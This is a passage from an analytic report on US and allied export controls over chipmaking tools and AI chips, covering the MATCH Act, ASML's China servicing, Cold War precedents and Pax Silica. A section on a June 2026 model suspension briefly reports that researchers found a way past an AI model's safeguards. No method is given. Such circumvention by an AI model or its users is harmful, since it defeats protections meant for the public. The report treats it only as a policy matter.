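On 12 November 2026 the chairmen of three House committees called for Congress to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, and he approved it on 3 December, Maggie Eastland reported in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. She expected the final text within days. Both chambers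 still had to pass the defence bill, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

Eastland's sources told her that negotiators had made few changes. The main change lets companies service restricted machines if they get US permission. This matches the replacement text, which suggests that negotiators worked from it. Eastland does not say whether allies would have 150 or 240 days.

### The argument over the Act

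Supporters of the Act want to stop legal sales and servicing that help China make AI chips. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington advocacy group, says the Act would close "the allied gap" in the controls. The bill covers whole companies as well as particular plants because, lawmakers argue, Chinese companies can buy machines for an older factory and later move them to a more advanced one. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports this argument and quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calling the Act critical to "U.S. and allied dominance in advanced chipmaking".

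They have a commercial reason too. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), a press release from Senator Pete Ricketts' office, promises to level the playing field for American technology companies. This is a complaint about free-riding, and it has some basis on servicing, because American toolmakers have given up servicing contracts that their Dutch and Japanese competitors kept.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market. If he is right, ASML will eventually lose its Chinese sales whatever the Dutch government does, so giving them up now would cost it less than it seems.

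The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington deciding for it. In Beijing on 25 November 2026, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters that his government was focused on making sure the MATCH Act did not pass. The next day Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands would "not be told what to do", according to Arab News' *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH Act chipmaking export controls with Trump*. Prime Minister Rob Jetten said he would raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

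Jetten also thinks the policy would fail. If the allies restrict ASML's access to the world market too much, he said, "we will only spur innovation in China." Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, made the same argument in October. It has some merit, because machines already in China would remain there after a ban, and Chinese engineers could take them apart and copy them. But Chinese toolmakers have had strong reasons to replace ASML since at least 2019, and it is hard to say how much a ban would speed them up.

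Another complaint is that Washington is inconsistent, because it has let Nvidia sell some of its AI chips to China while asking the Dutch to hold back the machines for making them. The complaint became somewhat weaker in December, because Congress was attaching tighter limits on chip sales to the same defence bill.

Other European governments have taken the Dutch side. Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense* quotes the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed" and that Europe's own controls allow "no leakage". Supporters of the Act could accept the second point and still want the Act passed, because Šefčovič seems to mean that restricted machines do not get past the controls, while the Act's sponsors object to machines and services that the Dutch government permits.

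President Emmanuel Macron said that Europe "must show solidarity" when a member state comes under economic pressure, and the French trade minister said that all the EU's instruments remained available. An outside threat seems to be drawing Europe together, but the threat comes from Washington. This departs from the prediction, because we are counting the whole US-led bloc as the in-group.

In Beijing, Berendsen and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, issued a joint declaration in which they reaffirmed the importance of consultations between their countries on export controls and said they would keep talking about semiconductors. The Global Times, which reports this, has an interest in making the Western allies look divided. Even so, an ally under pressure to restrict its sales to China agreed to discuss those restrictions with China, which we would not expect if the bloc were tightening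 its cooperation. The declaration did not commit the Netherlands to relax any controls.

### What a servicing ban would cost ASML

ASML's sales in China grew quickly after the controls began, and have since fallen back:

| Year | China's share of ASML's total sales |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 36% |
| 2025 | 29% |
| 2026 (company forecast) | about 20% |

The figures to 2024 come from ASML's annual reports, and those for 2025 and 2026 come from Zhang. Some accounts, including IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), put China's share for 2025 at 33 percent instead of 29.1 percent, probably because they count only machine sales, for which ASML publishes a separate regional breakdown. ASML's total sales in 2025 were €32.7 billion, and 29.1 percent of that is about €9.5 billion. Machines brought in about €24.5 billion, and 33 percent of that is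 about €8.1 billion. The €1.4 billion difference would then be maintenance and upgrades, which is close to the usual estimate of ASML's servicing income in China ($1 billion to $1.5 billion). CSIS's figure of 27 percent may rest on a different count.

Dassen estimates that a full ban on servicing would cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating income by 16 to 17 percent. On 2025 sales, the lost revenue would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion, more than three times what ASML seems to earn from servicing in China. He must therefore be counting lost machine sales as well, since few factories would buy a machine that nobody could repair. Now that negotiators have replaced the ban with a licence requirement, the loss would depend on how many licences US officials granted.

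These numbers give a rough estimate of *c* in the decision rule, *g* × *v* + *s* > *c*. Operating income is a better measure than revenue, because a company that sells less also spends less. ASML's operating income was a little over €11 billion in 2025, so the loss would be about €1.9 billion a year. This figure may overstate the cost to the Netherlands, because many of ASML's shareholders live abroad, or understate it, because it leaves out losses to Dutch workers and suppliers.

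Suppose, for illustration, that ending ASML's servicing were worth €10 billion a year to the whole bloc. Without any threat from Washington, the Dutch government would agree to end it if it gave that gain a weight (*g*) above 0.19. The required weight rises if Beijing retaliates. In October 2025 China stopped exports by Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company based in the Netherlands, after the Dutch government had temporarily taken control of it. Evertiq's *Dutch delegation heads to China as Nexperia exports resume* (2025) reports that the disruption quickly spread through European manufacturing. If retaliation cost the Netherlands another €2 billion, *g* would have to exceed 0.39.

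Jetten's argument is about *v*. If a ban mainly pushed China to build its own machines, it might be worth €4 billion to the bloc instead of €10 billion, and *g* would have to be nearly a half to justify it, even with no retaliation. If the ban made the bloc less safe, no amount of concern for the allies would justify it. So a Dutch refusal need not mean that they care little about the bloc.

Servicing seems to matter more to the bloc than new sales do. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+, but without ASML's maintenance, output from Chinese factories would start to suffer within 12 to 18 months.

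The MATCH Act would change this calculation. If the Netherlands refused to restrict servicing, the United States would claim the power to restrict it anyway. ASML would probably have to obey because it depends on American parts, including EUV light sources that it makes in San Diego. Refusing would therefore no longer save the €1.9 billion. The penalty avoided by complying (*s*) would be about as large as the cost, so even a very small *g* would be enough to make complying worthwhile. If the Dutch government adopted the controls on the last day before the deadline, we would learn almost nothing about how much it valued the common effort.

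The Dutch government might still prefer to let Washington impose the controls. ASML would lose the sales either way, but Beijing would have less reason to punish the Netherlands for a rule its government had opposed. ASML, however, could be worse off than the government. China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML might break Chinese law by obeying US law.

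### CoCom and the Cold War precedents

The United States had similar trouble with its allies during the Cold War. In 1949 it and several West European governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Japan joined in 1952. The members kept lists of goods that none of them would sell to communist countries unless the others agreed to an exception. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the lists under its own law. But the lists made backfilling harder, because a German company could not openly accept an order that a French one had refused.

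Washington also used threats during the Cold War. A 1951 law allowed it to cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. The allies did much of what it wanted while they needed the aid and the Korean War continued. In 1957, with the war over and American aid much reduced, Britain dropped the especially strict rules that CoCom had adopted for China, and most other members soon did the same.

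The closest precedent for the MATCH Act is the pipeline dispute of 1982. West European companies had contracted to supply equipment for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying such equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that made equipment under American licences.

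Britain, France, West Germany and Italy objected. The French government ordered the French subsidiary of an American company to deliver its compressors, and Britain used a law against foreign interference in its trade. The US government then cut several European companies off from American oil and gas technology, but they kept shipping. In November Reagan lifted the sanctions, after the allies agreed to study energy trade with the Soviet Union and strengthen CoCom's controls on strategic goods. The pipeline opened not long afterwards.

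European governments have defeated a similar American claim before, and that dispute ended in an agreement on controls that both sides could accept. But the companies in 1982 needed American technology mainly to complete one contract, whereas ASML needs American parts for as long as it makes machines. Reagan could also withdraw the 1982 restrictions himself because he had ordered them, but a president cannot repeal an Act of Congress alone.

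In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines in violation of CoCom rules. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. The machines could shape submarine propellers, and American officials said they had helped make Soviet submarines quieter, though it is unclear how much they helped. The sale came to light only because an insider reported it. Japan then strengthened its export law, and Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years.

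Even when the allies faced the Soviet army, some companies secretly free-rode, and enforcement improved only after a scandal in the United States. The allies also had much less trade to lose then, because the Soviet Union was never as important a customer to them as China is to ASML and Tokyo Electron. CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, makes decisions by consensus and includes Russia, so Washington has had to negotiate over chip tools with one or two governments at a time.

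### How much of the alignment was voluntary

Every major tightening of Dutch and Japanese tool controls between 2019 and 2024 came after a US request or a US rule. This sequence does not prove that every change was coerced, because the United States may have worried about Chinese chips earlier, and its allies may have agreed once they saw the evidence.

The EUV decision looks the most voluntary. The US government pressed hard for it but apparently lacked the legal power to impose it, and the Dutch government has kept EUV machines from China ever since. The 2023 controls are harder to judge, because Washington had not applied the foreign direct product rule to ASML's machines but could threaten to. Both allies wrote their own rules, which left out older immersion machines and most servicing, so they did more than copy an American text. The September 2024 change responded to a US rule already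 in force.

The allies' willingness also shows in what they did in 2025, when the Trump administration was considering weaker controls. Both kept their existing controls and added new ones that April, when Dutch controls on certain measuring and inspection machines took effect alongside the new Japanese ones. This evidence is imperfect, because either country could have lost its exemption from US rules by giving up its controls. Governments also seldom prepare such measures in a few months, so work on the new ones had probably begun earlier.

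The best evidence on the other side is the servicing of ASML's immersion machines in China. Sales and servicing involve the same machines, governments, rivalry and stated danger. Yet the allies restricted sales where US rules pressed on them, and allowed servicing, which US rules did not stop foreign companies from providing. Cost could also explain the difference, since an ally gives up one order when it blocks a sale but may lose a customer when it ends maintenance.

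Snyder's theory predicts this case no better. It led us to expect Japan to concede more than the Netherlands, but both countries left the same gap in their export controls.

The Netherlands and Japan seem to have had their own reasons for accepting that China should not have the most advanced chipmaking machines, but American pressure probably explains most of what they did about older ones.

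## AI chips, models and joint projects inside the US-led group

The US government has asked the Netherlands and Japan to turn away Chinese customers, and it has to decide whether to do the same with its own exports. American companies design most of the world's AI chips and many of its most capable models. Washington's export decisions on these products show whether the bloc's strongest member gives up the sales it asks others to give up. They also indicate which countries Washington counts as members, since officials who write a chip rule have to decide which countries may buy freely.

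### What the United States gave up first

The October 2022 controls cost American companies money well before they cost allied companies any. Nvidia needed a licence to sell its best chips in China, and American toolmakers lost customers whom Tokyo Electron could still serve. Nvidia then designed slower chips for China, the A800 and H800, but BIS blocked those too in October 2023.

If the export controls make the allies safer, a country that gives up sales before its allies have promised anything is contributing to the common effort. Olson and Zeckhauser would expect this of the largest ally, which may gain enough from the controls to accept the lost sales even if no other ally joins. The United States also had its own lead to protect, so it may have acted without much concern for the Dutch or the Japanese.

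The US contribution has been less steady since. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 export limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for stock and orders it could no longer use. That summer the administration let sales resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

### The country tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

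In October 2023 BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to several countries that are not rivals of the United States, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It had found Chinese organisations using third countries to get restricted goods (Mondaq, *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration went much further with its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted every country into one of three tiers.

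The 18 countries in the top tier could buy advanced chips freely. Globes' *Biden includes Israel in graphics processor export restrictions* lists Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the UK among them. China, Russia, Iran and others in the bottom tier faced an almost complete embargo. Each of the roughly 150 countries in between would get a total quota of 50,000 advanced chips for 2025 through 2027.

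Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?* describes several ways around the quotas for middle-tier countries. A government could double its quota by signing a security agreement with Washington, and a company that passed US checks could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the quota. American cloud companies could build data centres abroad, but had to keep at least half their computing capacity in the US and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. The rule also introduced controls on model weights, beginning with closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

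Israel, Poland and Ukraine were all in the middle tier. Poland is a NATO member, and Israeli engineers design chips for some of the American companies whose products the rule would have rationed. If the top tier was Washington's in-group, that group was much smaller than its list of allies and partners. Fear of chips reaching China explains these placements better than dislike does, because the Biden administration wanted to stop shipments through friendly countries as well as neutral ones.

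The tiers never took effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the announcement also created doubt about an older requirement for licences to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this left a loophole open for a year and that nobody knows how many chips went through it. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) treats the guidance as confirming a requirement that had applied since November 2023, but even on that reading Washington had left its own rule unclear while it worried about leaks from other countries.

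### Selling the H200 to China

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The US government would take 25 percent of the revenue, according to *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece in Singapore's Business Times.

BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) lists the conditions for these exports. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must show that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. The law firm Pillsbury adds that shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships for use in the United States. Neither the capacity requirement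 nor the shipment cap protects customers in Japan or the Netherlands, who might also be waiting for chips.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. Their figure comes from licensing records that a House committee chairman released. Tencent was to get 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000, though the Pentagon now classes both as Chinese military companies. No chips had shipped under these approvals by May, and Nvidia later stopped selling the H200 to China. Eastland reports that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

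The United States is an unusual case under the decision rule *g* × *v* + *s* > *c*. No ally can punish it much, so its *s* is close to zero, and its government gets a quarter of the revenue from each sale, which raises *c*. It put a price on sales that it wanted others to refuse without compensation. Few of the chips seem to have reached China, at least as much because Chinese customers were reluctant to order them as because of American restraint.

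The chip sales to China would not count as free-riding if they made the bloc safer. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang argues that shutting his company out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten says much the same about lithography, but members of Congress reject the argument when it comes from him. Washington could reply that it can stop supplying chips next year, while a lithography machine keeps producing them for a long time. That distinction is fair, but it supports cautious sales of old chips rather than machines, and 880,000 chips is a large number to approve.

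### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent them, often in Southeast Asia. A Commerce Department rule effective 19 November 2026 restricts this by controlling the chips that go into foreign data centres. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). The rule treats companies from other countries under a US arms embargo the same way.

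TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750. This is low compared with the tens of thousands of chips or more that companies use to train leading models.

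An operator cannot avoid the test by splitting a customer's work between connected sites, because the test counts their combined capacity. The test also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt unless they generate text, images, audio, video or software. A data centre that already supplies a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

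The rule also requires licences by destination, whoever the data centre's customers are. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and National Law Review between them describe how officials will treat applications:

| Where the chips go | Licence needed? | How officials treat applications |
|---|---|---|
| China and other countries under a US arms embargo | Yes | Presumption of refusal, but case by case for some weaker chips going to China |
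| Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil | Yes, unless the buyer or user has US headquarters or a US parent | Case by case |
| UAE | Yes, unless the buyer and all users are preapproved | Presumption of approval |
| Other countries that already needed licences, such as Qatar | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Most close allies, such as Japan and the Netherlands | No, unless the data-centre test applies | Case by case if it does |

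Japan and the Netherlands are clearly part of the US-led group, but Singapore is harder to place. It has military ties to the United States, yet its applications for AI chips face a stricter test than Qatar's. Singapore and Malaysia both have large data-centre industries that serve Chinese customers, and Washington seems to sort countries by where chips leak rather than by how close their ties to the United States are.

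The exception for American companies matters more for allies. An American firm that builds a data centre in Malaysia can receive chips without one of the new country licences, as long as the exporter files monthly reports, while a Japanese firm that builds there needs a licence. The reason may be that US officials can question and fine American companies more easily, but the exception still excludes all foreign companies, including those from allied countries.

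Most shipments to the UAE need a licence, but officials start from the assumption that they will grant it. Holland & Knight lists this as a new licence requirement, while Legal 500 describes the rule as preserving favourable treatment that BIS granted in July 2026.

Israeli start-ups may have to wait for US permission before a foundry such as TSMC can deliver chips they designed themselves. A foundry that makes an advanced AI chip now needs a US licence to send it anywhere unless the chip's designer is "approved" or "authorized". Israeli companies cannot qualify as authorized, and Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for those that BIS has not already approved.

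Other governments also have to help enforce the rule. The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and might respond with import restrictions or by adding organisations to the Entity List. A few days before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia may have wanted the information for its own purposes, but the United States was already pressing the region over smuggling, so the requirement is poor evidence of voluntary alignment.

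### Two bills and a scandal

The AI Overwatch Act is one of two bills that would put tighter limits into law. As introduced in the House, it would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China. Congress could then block a licence by enacting a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). That would be hard if the president objected, since he can veto a joint resolution.

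Negotiators have since added a ban on selling Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, to China. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. The revised bill would also restrict remote access to such chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.

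Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Lawmakers had agreed to attach both to the same defence bill as the MATCH Act, but the defence bill still had to pass. If it passes, allies will have a little more reason to believe that the United States will keep its own limits. Washington's chip policy has been hard to predict since 2025, and that kind of uncertainty lowered attackers' contributions in Reddmann and colleagues' experiment.

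The Business Times piece argues that a scandal allowed these stalled bills to advance. In late October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset who had a close relationship with Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Huang admitted an affair with her but said he had never believed she was a spy, and Beijing rejected the allegation. He resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. On 1 December he conceded to House investigators that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but maintained that the company had obeyed the law.

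The timing supports this view. A year earlier, Congress had left the Gain AI Act out of the defence bill, as Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025) records. The act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, and Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House backing. The rivalry had not obviously sharpened by November 2026, when Trump and Xi were discussing AI risk in Shenzhen, but Nvidia could no longer defend itself as well.

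But the bills had support before the scandal. A House committee advanced the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's defence bill already included all three measures while the scandal was still unfolding, though Kasanmascheff describes the chip ban as only a proposed Senate amendment on 23 November. The Democrats had also just won both chambers, which gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms before January. The scandal probably explains the bills' timing better than their broad support. The rivalry still mattered even if it had not changed, because the scandal was so damaging partly due to the alleged spy being Chinese.

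### Pax Silica

Joint projects are the allies' nearest equivalent to the harmless pool in the IPD-MD. The largest is Pax Silica, a coalition that the US State Department runs to secure supplies of chips, minerals, energy and other things AI needs. The Washington think tank ITIF (2026) counts seven founding signatories in December 2025: the United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Members have since produced two more texts.

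| Text | Signatories | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | An intention to pursue joint investment and protect sensitive technology |
| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | 35 | To favour regulation that helps innovation, and to cooperate on AI |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | What counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and an intention to set up working groups |

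Pax Silica's membership is broad. In June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed the EU, the Netherlands, India, Argentina and Kazakhstan among others, but not Taiwan, where TSMC is based. Ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK. No EU country signed, perhaps only because the State Department presented the declaration at a retreat for "founders".

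The State Department's announcement, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, describes a "working partnership with a common baseline". In the declaration, the signatories call the protection of sensitive technology "a shared endeavor", but none commits to blocking exports, spending money or letting others inspect its factories. The five working groups were still proposals. According to a footnote, some participants use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence.

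Sentinel Assam's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* lists several projects named by Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge: a $50 million US aid package for a logistics platform in Panama, a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University called Foundry School, and an industrial zone in the Philippines. The Panama platform, Pax Pass, is meant to speed members' AI goods through the country with advance approval and cargo checks. In June Helberg said it would start soon.

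These projects are real but small. The $50 million for Panama is about a fortieth of what ASML could lose each year under a full servicing ban, and comes from the US government, not from the members jointly. ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) noted in June that the alliance rested so far on declarations of principle. Because signing cost almost nothing, the twenty-five signatures don't show whether allies prefer joint projects to export controls of similar cost.

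A group can operate without a treaty, as CoCom did for 45 years, but CoCom had agreed lists of controlled goods, which Pax Silica lacks. Pax Silica's definition of sensitive technology could become the basis for such a list if the working groups get as far as making one.

Membership does not reliably bring better treatment, either. The day after the San Francisco signing ceremony, BIS released its chip rule, which imposed a new licence requirement on Singapore and created a new obstacle for Israel's chip designers. Qatar did better, but Israel also stands to receive many chips. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports that the United States approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar on 23 November, up to 200,000 of them for American-owned data centres. A week later, Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 chips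 in Israel by 2030.

The approval for Qatar alone is six times the quota the Diffusion Rule would have given a middle-tier country over three years. This shows that Washington will now trust some partners with far more chips than before, but it gives up little by selling them. American companies earn money from the sales and own the data centres that will house most of Qatar's chips. The only real drawback for the bloc is the risk that some chips leak to China.

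### The network of AI institutes

Several governments have institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In November 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

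No treaty binds the members, and each institute answers only to its own government, but their founding mission statement commits them to work together on research, testing and guidance. They have done some joint work, such as testing in 2025 whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) would leak private information or help with fraud, and comparing the results across several languages. Governments and foundations also promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content when the network first met.

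The sums are small, but members contribute staff time to joint tests, and the results help every member. Washington has not threatened countries to make them join. This is a better example of willing cooperation than most cooperation on chips. It is weaker evidence that rivalry causes cooperation, because the institutes would have good reason to compare testing methods even if China had no AI industry.

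### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Users in allied countries therefore lost access, and at first American customers did too.

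Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards removed. Anthropic said in a later statement, published by MLex (2026), that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The government apparently worried that people could use the model to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and disagreed that it justified withdrawing a product. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

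The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day with a new filter against attempts to exploit it (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). Mythos 5 returned first to US organisations, about 100 of which had regained access before the controls ended (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). As of 1 July, the government had cleared it for US organisations, but Anthropic still had to discuss access for its international partners.

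For 18 days, the order treated British and Chinese banks the same. Haste might explain this, because an order excluding all foreigners is quick to write. So might the government's separate dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Neither explains as well why officials restored access for American hospitals and banks before allied ones, because by then they had had more than two weeks to decide whether to include allies.

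Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, welcomed the order as protecting the security of "international partners and allies", among others. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that she ended the same post with "America First. Always". If security was the aim, allies may have benefited from the suspension even though they lost access. Still, the order restricted access to American nationals, whereas the experiments suggest that the group would include allies.

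### European moves toward independence

A European company that had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight, for reasons that neither it nor its government could influence. European leaders had wanted to depend less on American technology well before then. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That September ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, a French developer of AI models, and became its largest shareholder. In November France and Germany held a summit in Berlin on digital sovereignty.

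Unlike signing a declaration, ASML's investment cost money, but that money went to a European company, as would much of the public money. This fits Farrell and Newman's account of how partners act when a stronger state controls the supplies they need. It is also cooperation within a smaller group, like the French and EU support for the Netherlands over the MATCH Act, so it departs from the prediction that the whole US-led bloc would draw together.

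It needn't weaken the bloc, though. The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration want to reduce "excessive dependencies", and another trusted source of chips or models would help everyone if an American supplier failed. Europe hasn't chosen between the two courses. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 23 June 2026, while European customers were still locked out of Anthropic's models. In its notice, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission promised to work with global partners on AI and supply-chain security.

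Europe is a long way from independence. The EU aimed to make 20 percent of the world's chips by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission forecast 11.7 percent. The gigafactories would probably run mostly on Nvidia chips, which most EU countries can currently buy without a US licence.

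## China's national AI effort: consolidation and internal competition

The US government does not let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips, so China has a stronger reason than Europe to make its own. Beijing has put state money, party organisation and purchasing rules behind the effort. If a common rival makes people cooperate, Chinese firms and provinces should be sharing what they know and accepting inferior Chinese products for the common good. They use many more Chinese products than they did five years ago, but mostly because they no longer have a choice.

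### State money

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", was set up in 2014 and buys shares in chip companies instead of giving them grants. In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Wang puts the first phase at 138.7 billion yuan ($21.8 billion), the second (2019) at 204 billion yuan, and the third (2024) at 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). The first phase invested in the foundry SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmakers Naura and Piotech, among others. The third gets its money from the finance ministry, local governments and state banks, and concentrates on equipment and materials, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet (2026).

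According to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*, the fund aimed for China to meet 40 percent of its own demand for chips in 2020 and 70 percent in 2025. By one industry estimate, China met only about 16 percent in 2020. Still, several of the companies the fund backed now lead their fields in China.

The fund is also tying the industry together through ownership. In June 2026 it became SMIC's third-largest shareholder (Cao, 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). A month earlier, etnet relayed a Financial Times report that the fund was in talks to lead the first funding round of DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer of AI models, at a valuation of about $45 billion. Until then the fund had not publicly backed any developer of language models. A shareholder in the toolmaker, the foundry and the model developer can press all three to work together,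 even if their managers don't want to.

Newer funds target AI more directly. Two ministries set up a 60 billion yuan AI fund in January 2025, and less than a year later the government added a 100 billion yuan venture fund with three regional branches. State investors supplied 82 percent of the new money going into Chinese venture funds in 2024. Wang attributes this partly to the rivalry with the United States, which drove foreign investors out. But state investors were also replacing private money that Beijing had driven away with its 2021 crackdown on China's technology companies.

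### Party commissions and national plans

In March 2023 the Communist Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission, which sits above the ministries and sets national research priorities. The South China Morning Post's *China’s Communist Party to take science and tech reins* presents it as part of a plan to counter US-led containment. IGCC (2025), a University of California research institute, thinks the commission almost returns the leadership of Chinese science to the highly centralised system the party ran during the Cold War.

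The commission helps run what Chinese officials call the "new whole-nation system", in which the state, companies, universities and banks concentrate on a few national goals. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi’s ‘New National System’ Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment*, Party leaders choose the goals, which include AI and chips, and central commissions align ministries and regions with them and check on progress. Private companies must follow these priorities to get state support, according to Johnson (2025), in *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*.

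It is hard to say how much this has achieved. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, finds that coordination is strongest when the leadership sets goals and weaker when officials carry them out. The provincial departments that handle industrial projects still answer mainly to their provincial governments.

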